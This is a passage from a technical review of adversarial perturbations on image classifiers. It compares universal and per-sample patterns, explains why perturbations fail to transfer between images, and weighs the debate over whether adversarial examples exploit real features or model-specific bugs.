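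Finally, they enlarged and shrank a universal "bird" pattern. On ordinary networks, its success rate rose with its size. The adversarially trained network did not respond to it at any size, although it did respond to a universal pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 30 computed specifically for that network. If the ordinary pattern had worked mainly by slightly changing robust features, enlarging it should eventually have affected the robust network too. Patches of the pattern, including the most bird-like ones, gave the same result. The faint bird's head is therefore probably a non-robust feature, even though people can recognise it.

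### Transfer to a second network

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer between models because different networks learn similar non-robust features from the same kind of data. They trained five network designs on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

If universal patterns contain less of this shared signal, they should transfer less. Park and colleagues tested this by making both kinds of perturbation on one ResNet-18, then testing the perturbed images on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. They counted only images that had fooled the first network and did not belong to the target class, so the universal patterns' lower success rate on the first network could not affect the comparison. Per-sample perturbations made both of the other networks predict the target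 class more often than universal ones did, for all ten target classes.

### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues then varied the number of images that share a pattern, and repeated the retraining test at each step.

| Images sharing a pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

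Accuracy drops as soon as two images share a pattern, stays roughly level up to eight images, and then falls steeply. The one-image figure appears to be the best of several training settings, while the others come from a single setting, so the first drop may be somewhat exaggerated. Tuning is unlikely to explain the 23-point fall between 8 and 16 images, because both used the same setting.

The patterns became clearly recognisable only when about 64 or more images shared them. By then, most of the signal for a new network had already gone. Patterns shared by 16 or 32 images had lost much of that signal without gaining much recognisable content. The recognisable content therefore can't have displaced the signal, at least not in any simple way.

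The first drop is larger than we would expect if it came only from two images dividing the budget between them. In that case, a pattern shared by two images with a budget of 6.0 should work about as well in the retraining test as per-sample perturbations with a budget of 3.0. But the per-sample perturbations gave 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for the shared ones. Sharing the budget need not even halve it, because two perpendicular perturbations of equal length could each measure 4.2 within a total of 6.0.

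The loss must come from some other effect of requiring the pattern to work on two images at once. Park and colleagues suggest that the pattern has to interact with different non-robust features in different images. This would fit a search that uses the most easily changed features when it has only one image, but has to drop many of them when a second image responds differently. Across a whole training set, per-sample perturbations would then contain a wide range of features, while shared patterns would contain only a few. The experiment rules out the divided budget as the cause but does not test this alternative.

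Making the images more alike raised accuracy only slightly, so in this respect class-wise patterns are almost the same as universal ones. Accuracy was 23.2% when images of all classes shared a pattern and 23.9% when the images all came from one class, such as dogs. Restricting them further to a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier, gave 27.1%.

Recognisable content can also come from a single photograph. Park and colleagues fitted a pattern to many altered copies of one image, and it looked similar to the universal patterns, though less distinct. The DTMI attack does something comparable with random resizing and padding.

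### Recognisable content in other perturbations

Per-sample perturbations sometimes contain recognisable content. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs on 270 networks. For each photograph, they used ten slightly noisy copies per network and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

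Perturbations from a single network looked like noise. When VGG-16 was given only the perturbation, it picked the photograph's class from 20 options correctly about 5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the averaged perturbations, it was right 38% to 56% of the time, depending on the attack. People who saw the averaged perturbations from one of the attacks chose the right class 80.7% of the time.

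They usually recognised the object in the photograph itself, with light and dark reversed. Adding a reversed shark to a photograph of a shark lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. The universal patterns of Park and colleagues instead contain pieces of the target class. Targeted per-sample perturbations sometimes added features of the target, such as a larger, redder crest when the attack turned a hen into a cock, but this was clear only for closely related classes. For a change such as car to snake, the perturbations from different networks differed so much that they tended to cancel out when averaged.

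Both studies combine many gradients, one across images and the other across networks, and recognisable shapes emerge in both. So a per-sample perturbation from one network may well contain recognisable features that noise hides.

Menn and colleagues suggest that these hidden features partly explain the results of the retraining test, since a new network could learn from features that match its new labels. Park and colleagues' results are a reason not to give this explanation much weight, because their universal patterns had the most recognisable content but gave some of the lowest accuracies.

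Recognisable content can also easily mislead a person looking at a pattern. Huang and colleagues found that their untargeted universal patterns for CLIP often resembled buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. As they used more models in the search, the shapes became clearer and the attacks more successful. But CLIP models matched these building-like patterns with unrelated ideas, such as cheese. The patch test of Park and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how the network responds to each piece. The content also depends on the training data, as CLIP models trained on satellite and aerial images gave patterns that looked like such images.

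Some universal patterns reflect the network's design instead of any object. Wang and colleagues attacked pathology models that are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small squares before processing it. Their universal patterns often contained a visible grid aligned with those squares. Such a pattern would probably tolerate shifts by a whole square better than shifts by part of one. That tolerance would be narrower than Park and colleagues' argument implies for a network that treats all positions alike.

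Nobody seems to have repeated the retraining comparison on transformers or on models the size of CLIP. Park and colleagues ran it only with ResNet-18 and ten classes, because building the training sets for the full ImageNet would have taken too much computation. The difference between 74.5% and 23.2% is therefore well supported only for small convolutional networks attacked with targeted PGD.

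## Why can a perturbation fail on other images and still be fully effective on its own?

A per-sample perturbation has to work on only one image, and nearly all of its effect can depend on that image. A transfer test measures its effect on images in general, which can be very different. In a model with two-pixel inputs, every image can have a perturbation that fools the model but works on no other image. Real networks are harder to analyse, but several experiments indicate how their perturbations come to depend on particular images.

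### Average effect and interaction effect

Let s(x) be the network's margin on an image x, which is the logit of the true label minus the highest other logit. The network is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ changes the margin by

Δ(x, δ) = s(x + δ) − s(x).

The pattern's average effect, a(δ), is the mean of Δ(x, δ) over many recipient images. The remainder, I(x, δ) = Δ(x, δ) − a(δ), is the interaction effect, which differs from image to image.

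Suppose a network labels a photograph of a violin correctly with a margin of 5, and the photograph's own perturbation lowers the margin by 8, to −3. The same perturbation lowers the margins of a thousand other photographs by 1 on average. The average effect is −1, and the interaction effect on the violin is −7. A transfer test can detect only the average effect, because it leaves out the one image on which the interaction effect of −7 occurs. If the other photographs have margins well above 1, few of them change label, and the transfer rate is close to zero.

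A perturbation's transfer rate depends on both its average effect on the recipient images and how that effect varies between them. If it lowers the margin by 4 on half of the recipients and raises it by 4 on the rest, its average effect is zero, but it still fools every image in the first half whose margin was below 4. This variation arises by chance, because the attacker optimised the perturbation only for its effect on the donor.

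Part of a donor's interaction effect may come from the donor image being easy to disturb, rather than from the match between pattern and image. Testing every donor's perturbation on every recipient can separate the two. Suppose a donor's own perturbation lowers its margin by 10 but lowers other images' margins by only 1 on average, an interaction effect of −9. If other donors' perturbations lower this donor's margin by 3, compared with 1 for a typical image, then 2 of the 9 points come from the image being easy to disturb and the other 7 from the match.

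With a linear score w·x + b, Δ is w·δ for every image, so there is no interaction. In a deep network, a small perturbation changes the margin by approximately g(x)·δ, where g(x) is the gradient of the margin at x. The average effect is then the average gradient times δ, and the interaction effect comes from the difference between the image's own gradient and the average one. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses the same product of gradient and perturbation, one class at a time, to measure how far a perturbation pushes an image towards each class.

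We can roughly calculate how much a transfer test can miss. Suppose every image's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Each gradient then has length √10, or about 3.16. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best perturbation for an image points directly against its gradient and lowers its margin by 3.16. On any other image, only the shared part counts, so the same perturbation lowers the margin by 0.32. A universal pattern directly against the shared part would lower every margin by 1. In this example, per-sample perturbations do a tenth as much damage to other images as to their own, and less than a third as much as a good universal pattern could do.

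### Two images that no shared pattern can fool

The interaction effect can also account for a perturbation's whole effect. For example, a model might score an image by multiplying its two pixel values and assign it to the class "positive" if the score is above zero. Image A is (1, 0.1) and image B is (−1, −0.1). Both score 0.1, so both are assigned to "positive". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2.

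| Perturbation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, −0.2), fitted to A | −0.1 (error) | 0.3 |
| (0, +0.2), fitted to B | 0.3 | −0.1 (error) |

Each of the two images has a perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, so per-sample attacks cause errors on 100% of the images. The transfer rate is 0% because each perturbation moves the other image further from an error.

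No single perturbation flips both A and B. Within the budget, the attacker can't change the sign of the first pixel, which is positive in A and negative in B. Flipping A therefore requires lowering the second pixel by more than 0.1, while flipping B requires raising it by more than 0.1, so the best universal or class-wise pattern flips only one of them. In the earlier four-image example, patterns failed to transfer because flipping different classes required opposite changes or because the margins were too large. Neither explanation applies here, since A and B have the same class and margin.

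A perturbation (d₁, d₂) changes the score by x₁d₂ + x₂d₁ + d₁d₂. Only the last term is the same for every image, and it is zero for both perturbations in the table, so their effects depend entirely on the image. Each perturbation's average effect over the two images is also zero. Testing the patterns without an image would not reveal their effects either, since (0, −0.2) and (0, +0.2) both get a score of exactly zero.

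The example proves that a model can be totally vulnerable even when the transfer rate is zero, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A product is the simplest case in which one part of the input determines how a change to another part affects the output. Deep networks contain many such dependencies, which an attacker can exploit. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a physical attack in which the same perturbation produces different outputs depending on whether a triggering context is present. It measures the interaction between perturbation and context with an index from cooperative game theory, which the attacker can maximise by gradient ascent.

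### Cancelling an image's own features

A perturbation can cancel an image's own features, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect and found mainly in untargeted perturbations. It can also add another class's features, which they call the generation effect and which is more common in targeted attacks. Masking would make a perturbation specific to its own image, because it cancels that image's features.

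A photograph of a dog has no shark features to cancel, so a perturbation that masks a shark should do little to it. Suppose one unit in a network measures how well part of the image matches a shark's fin, and outputs the match if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the shark photograph, the perturbation lowers the match, and therefore the output, from 1 to 0.2. On the dog photograph, the match is already −0.5, so lowering it further leaves the output at zero. Even if the perturbation did lower the "shark" score, the dog's label would not change, because it depends on other scores. A second shark in a different pose would have its fin elsewhere in the image, so the perturbation might miss it too.

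People could usually recognise the object in Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations. To test whether these recognisable features cause the errors, the researchers split the averaged perturbation for each of their 200 photographs along the object's outline. They kept only the part inside or outside the outline and set each of its values to plus or minus 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255. They then added that part to the original photograph and tested four other networks on the result. They did this for three attack methods.

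| Added to the photograph | Average accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random noise of the same size | 82.0% |
| Background part only | 60.6–69.0% |
| Object part only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Whole perturbation | 13.2–19.7% |

The object part reduced accuracy far more than the background part, although it covered only about 45% of the image area. Menn and colleagues also raised the strength to about 25 levels in a version that averaged over the networks without adding noise to the photographs. Accuracy fell to 11.3% under the object part but levelled off above 61% under the background part.

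These results fit the masking explanation, but a network may simply be more sensitive to any well-chosen change on top of the object, whether or not the change cancels the object's features. An experimenter could rule this out with a transfer test that places another photograph's perturbation inside the same outline. Menn and colleagues did not transfer perturbations between images. They measured the masking effect in averaged perturbations, so its role in failed transfer is an inference.

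It is also unclear whether the inference applies to ordinary perturbations, which an attacker computes on one network and look like noise. Menn and colleagues argue that the features are present but hidden. Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible view by comparing logits. They propose that a per-sample perturbation corrupts the image's features more than random noise does, and forms its own features "only in combination with the image".

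### Adding features of another class

A perturbation that adds features should depend less on its image than one that removes them, because added features don't need anything in the image to cancel. If so, targeted perturbations should transfer between images better than untargeted ones with the same budget. None of the works discussed so far directly tests this prediction. It would also have exceptions. For example, a larger red crest makes a hen look like a cock only if the crest is on the hen's head.

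Masking and generation also overlap. Menn and colleagues' untargeted attacks on MNIST digits added new shapes, such as a blurred 4 over a 1. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that perturbations aimed at a target class became easier to interpret as the attack included more models. When Menn and colleagues averaged separate perturbations, the added features often cancelled out. Attacking the networks jointly may prevent this.

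The overlap is clearest in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, where Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed parts of the perturbation while keeping the image in place. They divided perturbed ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, deleted the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the true label's logit recovered and how far the target's logit fell. A square "suppresses" if the recovery is more than twice the fall, "promotes" if the fall is more than twice the recovery, and does both otherwise.

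When the attack changed the prediction from Japanese spaniel to bullfrog, the suppressing squares lay on the spaniel's face, and the promoting squares lay where the network now detected a bullfrog's face. When it changed the prediction from badger to computer, most squares promoted the target. Even a targeted perturbation can therefore have a part that is useful only when it covers the object in the donor image. Every measurement in this method also includes the interaction between the perturbation and its own image, which a transfer test misses.

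### The same effect inside the network from different pixels

Perturbations for two images can have different pixel patterns but push the network's internal values in the same direction. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this for targeted attacks. They took 50 images from each of eight ImageNet classes, including taxi, zebra and banana, and attacked each image towards each of the other seven classes. Using three attack methods on five networks, they produced 42,000 perturbed images.

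For each pair of clean and perturbed images, researchers subtracted a hidden layer's output for the clean image from its output for the perturbed one. They then broke these differences down into three main directions for each combination of starting class, target and attack. Moving a clean image's hidden values along just one or two of these directions raised the target's probability and lowered the original label's, although more slowly than the full change did.

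Many of the directions depended on the target class but hardly at all on the starting class. For the target "taxi" on ResNet-50, there were 63 directions, three for each combination of seven starting classes and three attacks. Two groups of about 20 each contained similar directions, and both groups included attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit.

This suggests another way for transfer to fail. An orange and a zebra may need the same internal change to become a "taxi", but different pixel patterns to produce it, because the layers between the pixels and that change respond differently to the two images. This is again an inference, since Mikriukov and colleagues did not exchange the perturbations between images. Their method also sets every decrease in a hidden value to zero before looking for directions, so it favours added features over removed ones and would mostly miss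 masking. They did not test untargeted attacks.

Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. They study superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Raising one class's score then changes the scores of others. In their simple linear network, the best perturbation for changing one class into another depends only on the two classes, so the same perturbation could be used on every image of a class.

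They also attacked vision transformers, which are not linear. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at that image to estimate how the perturbation changed every class's score. They compared these changes with a prediction from the last layer's weights, which depends on the original and new classes but not on the image. For example, when an attack turned a truck into a car, it also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as predicted from the weights.

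On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two, excluding the original and new classes, was 0.89 when the network had to represent its ten classes in a two-dimensional layer. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In tightly compressed networks, then, the class pair largely determines how an attack affects the other classes' scores, even though the attacker computes each perturbation from one image's gradients. In less compressed networks, the image or other factors account for much more of the effect.

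### Per-image patterns that do transfer

Perturbations computed for single images sometimes work on others. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) ran one of the largest transfer tests, using 1,000 images and testing each image's perturbation on the other 999. Their attack, ICE, first trains a model on several image collections. It then perturbs an image to make that model's class prediction as uncertain as possible, without using the true label. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 15 levels.

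The table shows how often the attack succeeded on CIFAR-100. Neither this dataset nor the target networks were used to train the attack. In the last column, the donor images come from a separate collection of larger photographs.

| Network | Image's own pattern | Pattern from another CIFAR-100 image | Pattern from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 56.3% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.2% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
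| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |
| DenseNet-26 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 90.1% |

Swapping patterns between images in the collection reduced their effectiveness by at most 2.3 percentage points, so these patterns gain almost nothing from being matched to their own images. On another collection, patterns taken from other images did better than the images' own by 2.7 to 7.7 points. The best per-sample perturbation is still at least as strong as any shared one, but ICE may not find it because it computes its patterns on a different model from the ones it attacks.

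The patterns transfer because they are nearly the same for every image. Each consists mainly of three sine waves, one for each colour. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attack without information about the label has to produce patterns that are only weakly correlated with the image's content. This fits the masking explanation, since a pattern made without regard to that content can't be tailored to cancel it. As with I-FGSM and DTMI, the choice of attack affects how much a pattern depends on its donor.

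### Ways a test can understate a pattern's average effect

A perturbation with a small average effect can be fully effective on its own image because of the interaction effect. Several features of a transfer test's design can also produce a low transfer rate even when the average effect is substantial.

A perturbation may fail on other images (the recipients) because they are harder to fool than the image it was made for (the donor). A pattern that lowers every margin by 2 fools a donor with a margin of 1 but fails on recipients with margins of 3. Difficulty can also vary by class. *SmoothFool* (2019) reports that very smooth per-sample perturbations fooled a CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the bird images but almost none of the car images. A transfer test with birds as donors and cars as recipients could therefore give a low rate even if the patterns contained nothing specific to their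 donors. This effect on transfer rates is inferred, not measured. To control for differences in difficulty, an experimenter can report each pair of classes separately, match donors and recipients by margin, and divide each recipient's change in margin by the change that its own perturbation causes.

A perturbation may also fail on another image because the object there is in a different place. Park and colleagues found that per-sample perturbations fail even on their own images after a small shift. They did not test whether aligning the objects in the donor and recipient images would restore the effect. An experiment could test this by cropping photographs of one class so that, for instance, all the faces line up, and comparing the transfer rate before and after.

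Clipping and resizing can damage the pattern before it reaches the network. If a donor's pixel is already at its maximum, clipping allows only a decrease there, so the isolated pattern acquires a faint negative of the donor. Menn and colleagues saw this in a photograph of a lemon and left their perturbed images unclipped, because the artefact could be mistaken for masking. Resizing blends neighbouring values, so a change of +10 next to one of −10 can average to zero. Jetley and colleagues measured this kind of loss when they shrank and enlarged perturbed images. Qin and colleagues avoided resizing by cropping patterns from larger donors to the size of the recipient, then setting every value to the full budget. A simple check is to put the pattern through the same processing, add it back to its donor, and confirm that it still fools the network.

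Some attacks also stop as soon as the label changes. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both look for the smallest perturbation that works, so the result has no extra strength to change the label of another image with a larger margin. Scaling every perturbation up to the same budget corrects for this. When Qin and colleagues left out the final step of their attack, which enlarges the average change per pixel, the success rate on an unseen ResNet-18 fell from 71.5% to 23.3%. That experiment tested transfer between models and image collections, but it shows how much strength can matter in a new setting.

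But scaling can alter a pattern. Setting every value to plus or minus the budget raises near-zero changes to full strength. When Menn and colleagues did this with ordinary perturbations computed on ResNet-50, the network's accuracy on the donors was 0% for a PGD-like attack but 7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Multiplying the whole pattern by one number avoids this problem because it preserves the pattern's direction.

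Counting labels also misses any change that doesn't cross the decision boundary, but recording the margins would reveal it. Recording the logits of the true label and the target separately, as Xu and colleagues did for parts of a perturbation, would also show whether a transferred pattern still adds features after losing its masking effect.

A low average over donors doesn't rule out a few patterns that transfer well. If 50 donors out of 1,000 have patterns that fool 60% of recipients and the rest fool 2%, the overall rate is only 4.9%, but an attacker who wanted a reusable pattern would pick one of the 50. Qin and colleagues report a single average over their 999,000 results for each network, which doesn't show how much the donors differ. An experimenter can publish the full distribution of donor rates, choose the best donors with one set of recipients, and measure their rates on another,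 since some donors would do well on the first set by luck.

### Ways a test can overstate it

Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any change flips their predicted class. Gupta and colleagues found that their class-wise patterns fooled ImageNet networks on 34–51% of images, while random perturbations fooled them on 8–10%. Depending on the network, noise could therefore also have flipped between about a sixth and three tenths of the images counted as successes. A perturbation that transfers to 10% of images on such a network may do no better than noise.

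Accuracy can miss these fragile images because labels can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. In Menn and colleagues' experiment, random noise raised one network's accuracy on 200 photographs from 81.5% to 83.0%, so at least three labels went from wrong to right. Each of these changes would have counted toward the noise's fooling rate. The noise baseline therefore has to count the same kind of change as the transfer test.

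Images that the network already gets wrong raise the transfer rate in two ways. They count as errors even if the pattern has no effect, and they probably tend to have two or more labels with similar scores, which makes their label easy to change. Three bird classifiers that Qin and colleagues attacked labelled only 48–55% of clean test images correctly, so about half of the images in a random transfer test on these models would be wrong before the pattern was added. Testing only on images that the network labels correctly removes the first effect and reduces the second, though the second is inferred rather than measured.

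A large budget can make a poorly matched pattern succeed. If a pattern has a tenth of its full effect on recipients, and donors and recipients have equal margins, it will fool the recipients at about ten times the size needed to fool the donor. The DeepFool pattern tested by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had this advantage because it was greatly stretched. Qin and colleagues found that lowering the budget from 15 to 8 levels cut the success rate of their nearly identical ICE patterns from 90.1% to 62.4% on ResNet-18 and from 56.3% to 26.9% on MobileNet-V3. Reporting the transfer rate at several sizes, including the smallest one that fools the donor, shows how much of the transfer depends on a large budget.

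Dominant labels can inflate a targeted success rate. If the attacker's target is a dominant label, a transferred pattern may produce that label just by disturbing the image, even if the pattern carries no features of the target. An experimenter can check for this by adding patterns of the same size aimed at other targets and counting how often the network still chooses the dominant label. Experiments have shown that dominant labels exist, but their effect on transfer tests is a reasoned possibility.

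### What the test measures correctly

For an attacker who must choose one pattern in advance, the relevant measure is its average effect across images. The attacker might print a transparent overlay for a camera, or add the same pattern to every picture that passes through a website. How the pattern interacts with the particular image it was computed for is then irrelevant, and a pattern with a low transfer rate on a fair sample of other images is a poor choice.

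Fixed patterns also have practical advantages over per-sample perturbations. *You Only Query Once* (2021) points out that when an attacker can only send images to the model and read its outputs, a per-sample attack often takes hundreds or thousands of queries about nearly identical images. The operator can easily detect these queries. A universal pattern needs no further queries once the attacker has found it. The paper's method finds such patterns without access to the model's internals, and they succeeded on more than 60–70% of images for many ImageNet classifiers.

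If the controls for noise, budget and margins are in place, a high transfer rate shows that the pattern has an effect that many images share, as the sine waves of Qin and colleagues do. A low rate supports only the narrower conclusion that this pattern, at this size, does little to the other images it was tested on. It doesn't rule out a better shared pattern, since in the calculation with shared and individual gradients the best universal pattern was more than three times as effective on other images as a transferred one. It also doesn't limit an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every image, because that attacker never needs to reuse one.

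## Does failed transfer show that a perturbation is only a quirk of one model?

When a perturbation fails on other images, it is tempting to conclude that it exploits an accident of one network's training and has nothing to do with how real objects look. The reasoning has three premises:

1. If a perturbation works by changing a real feature, meaning one that helps to identify objects in ordinary images, it should work on any image.
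2. This perturbation does not work on other images.
3. A perturbation that fools a model without changing a real feature exploits a quirk of that model.

A well-controlled transfer test can show that a perturbation fails on other images, but this doesn't make the perturbation a quirk of one model. Real features don't have to work on every image, as a two-pixel example shows. It is harder to judge whether every perturbation that doesn't use a real feature is a quirk, because researchers disagree about what counts as a feature and how often attacks use one. A quirk of one model is also something that other models lack, and a transfer test between images can't establish this because it uses only one model.

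### A real feature with no shared pattern

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label. The same pattern of pixel changes need not raise or lower such a feature in every image.

The earlier model that multiplies its two pixel values shows why this matters. Suppose the data consist of two "positive" images, (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and two "negative" images, (1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1). The product of the pixels has the right sign for all four, so it is a useful feature. It is also non-robust, because changing the second pixel by 0.2 can reverse its sign.

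As before, adding (0, −0.2) turns the first positive image into (1, −0.1), which the model labels "negative", but makes the other one more firmly positive.

The perturbed image (1, −0.1) is identical to one of the ordinary negative images, so every model that classifies the four images correctly will label it "negative". The error is therefore not a quirk of this model, even though the perturbation fails to transfer across images within the class.

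Perturbed photographs are not identical to photographs of the target class, so the example shows only that failed transfer across images doesn't logically imply a quirk of one model. But the experiments of Park and colleagues are consistent with that conclusion. Their per-sample perturbations depended closely on the image, yet they fooled other networks more often than universal perturbations did, and a new network learned far more from them.

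### Features or bugs?

Nakkiran describes two ways adversarial examples could arise. They could be "bugs", which exploit directions irrelevant to classification because the network behaves badly on inputs unlike natural images. Or they could exploit "features", directions that carry information about the classes, in which case they should also fool other networks trained for the same task.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that much of adversarial vulnerability comes from features in the data. Their main evidence is the retraining test, in which a network trained on perturbed images with apparently wrong labels learns to classify clean images. They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that was harder to fool, so the vulnerability must depend partly on the data.

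*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this second experiment. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the originals. With a budget of 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%. Changing the data therefore helped substantially only against the smaller perturbations.

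The leakage of robust features that Goh measured could explain part of the retraining result. His robust features gave 23.5% accuracy, which he compares with the retrained network's 88% on the ImageNet subset. The matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, his features account for at least about a quarter of the retrained network's CIFAR-10 accuracy above chance.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, called leakage a valid concern and said it was one reason they also ran the test with a fixed label rule. Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule test. Leakage therefore does not overturn the main claim, but it can inflate results from random labels, including those of Park and colleagues.

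A second objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every collection of images has features that meet it. Suppose f measures how dog-like an image is, and g is zero on every natural image but changes greatly under a tiny perturbation. Then f + g correlates with the label, and an attacker can easily reverse that correlation. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from f and only g makes it vulnerable.

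Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. With the fixed label rule, an attack on f + g would change only g, and f would still indicate the original class. A network trained on those images would associate f with the wrong label and do badly on clean images. Their networks did far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that helps to classify real images. Because the definition alone is too broad, showing that a perturbation uses real features requires a test like this one.

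Later work has extended the feature view to other settings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it to medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images. If so, these features affect predictions even without an attack.

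### Features that only some training methods use

A perturbation can also exploit something that many models share but that depends on their training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* treats a feature as truly useful only if networks can learn from it under several training methods. One of its experiments uses versions of Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) that contain only robust or only non-robust features.

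With ordinary supervised learning, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with natural images. Under two self-supervised methods, the figures were about 7% and 14% with non-robust features, and 78% and 86% with robust features.

Adversarial images made on a supervised ResNet-50 also fooled other supervised networks with quite different architectures. But adversarial images transferred poorly between supervised and self-supervised networks, even when both had the same architecture. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

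A shortcut shared by thousands of independently trained supervised networks is not a quirk of one model, since an attacker can exploit it in all of them. But the results weaken the claim that such features are simply part of the data, because networks trained on the same data for a different task made little use of them.

### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran showed that genuine quirks exist by constructing perturbations that exploit them. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more copies of it from different random starting weights. At each step of PGD, he reduced the sum of two losses:

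L(f, x + δ, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y) over the ten copies.

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target label t. The second keeps the copies fᵢ predicting the true label y, so the search avoids changes that would also affect them. He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search. He also repeated the retraining test, moving every label to the next class. The table compares his perturbations with ordinary PGD.

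| Budget | Perturbation | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but almost never the new one. Retraining on them also failed. The new networks gave 71–76% of clean images the shifted label, so they had learned to recognise the visible objects and assign them the wrong labels.

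The perturbations may have contained a weak useful signal despite the 2.5% accuracy, because the visible objects may have outweighed it. To avoid this problem, Crawford and colleagues built similar perturbations with random target labels, so that visible objects no longer predicted the label. Retraining then gave 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

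Nakkiran also created a task in which a network becomes vulnerable although the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the training data, but memorising the wrong labels made it fragile. Once it fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of only 0.01 was enough to change its label for almost every test image.

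Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that removing the bugs would still leave adversarial examples that exploit features, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported a link between features and transfer across models, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed on other networks.

Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained with the fixed label rule rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's replication found this for ordinary ℓ2 perturbations, where the network gave 33.2% of clean images their true label and 27.3% the shifted one. But it found the reverse for ℓ∞ perturbations, with 23.7% given the true label and 40.4% the shifted one. So even ordinary perturbations differ in how strong a signal they give a new network.

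### Measuring how many perturbations are bugs

Once both sides accept that bugs and features exist, the remaining question is how often ordinary attacks use each. Crawford and colleagues estimate this by checking how much a perturbation affects other copies of the attacked network:

1. Train four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights.
2. Average the four networks' class probabilities for the original image, and again for the perturbed image.
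3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and largest when they have no class in common.
4. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and ordinary images of the target class.

Dividing corrects for the fact that confident networks produce larger distances between any two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' output as much as replacing the image with an ordinary one from the target class would. A score near 0 means it hardly changed their output, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbed image an adversarial bug.

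They applied this to targeted PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, counting only the attacks that changed the network's label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

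Bugs are common among the few attacks that succeed at a tiny perturbation budget, but almost absent at 8/255, a budget often used in CIFAR-10 experiments. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a feature does, but that PGD tends to change features instead of exploiting bugs once the budget is large enough.

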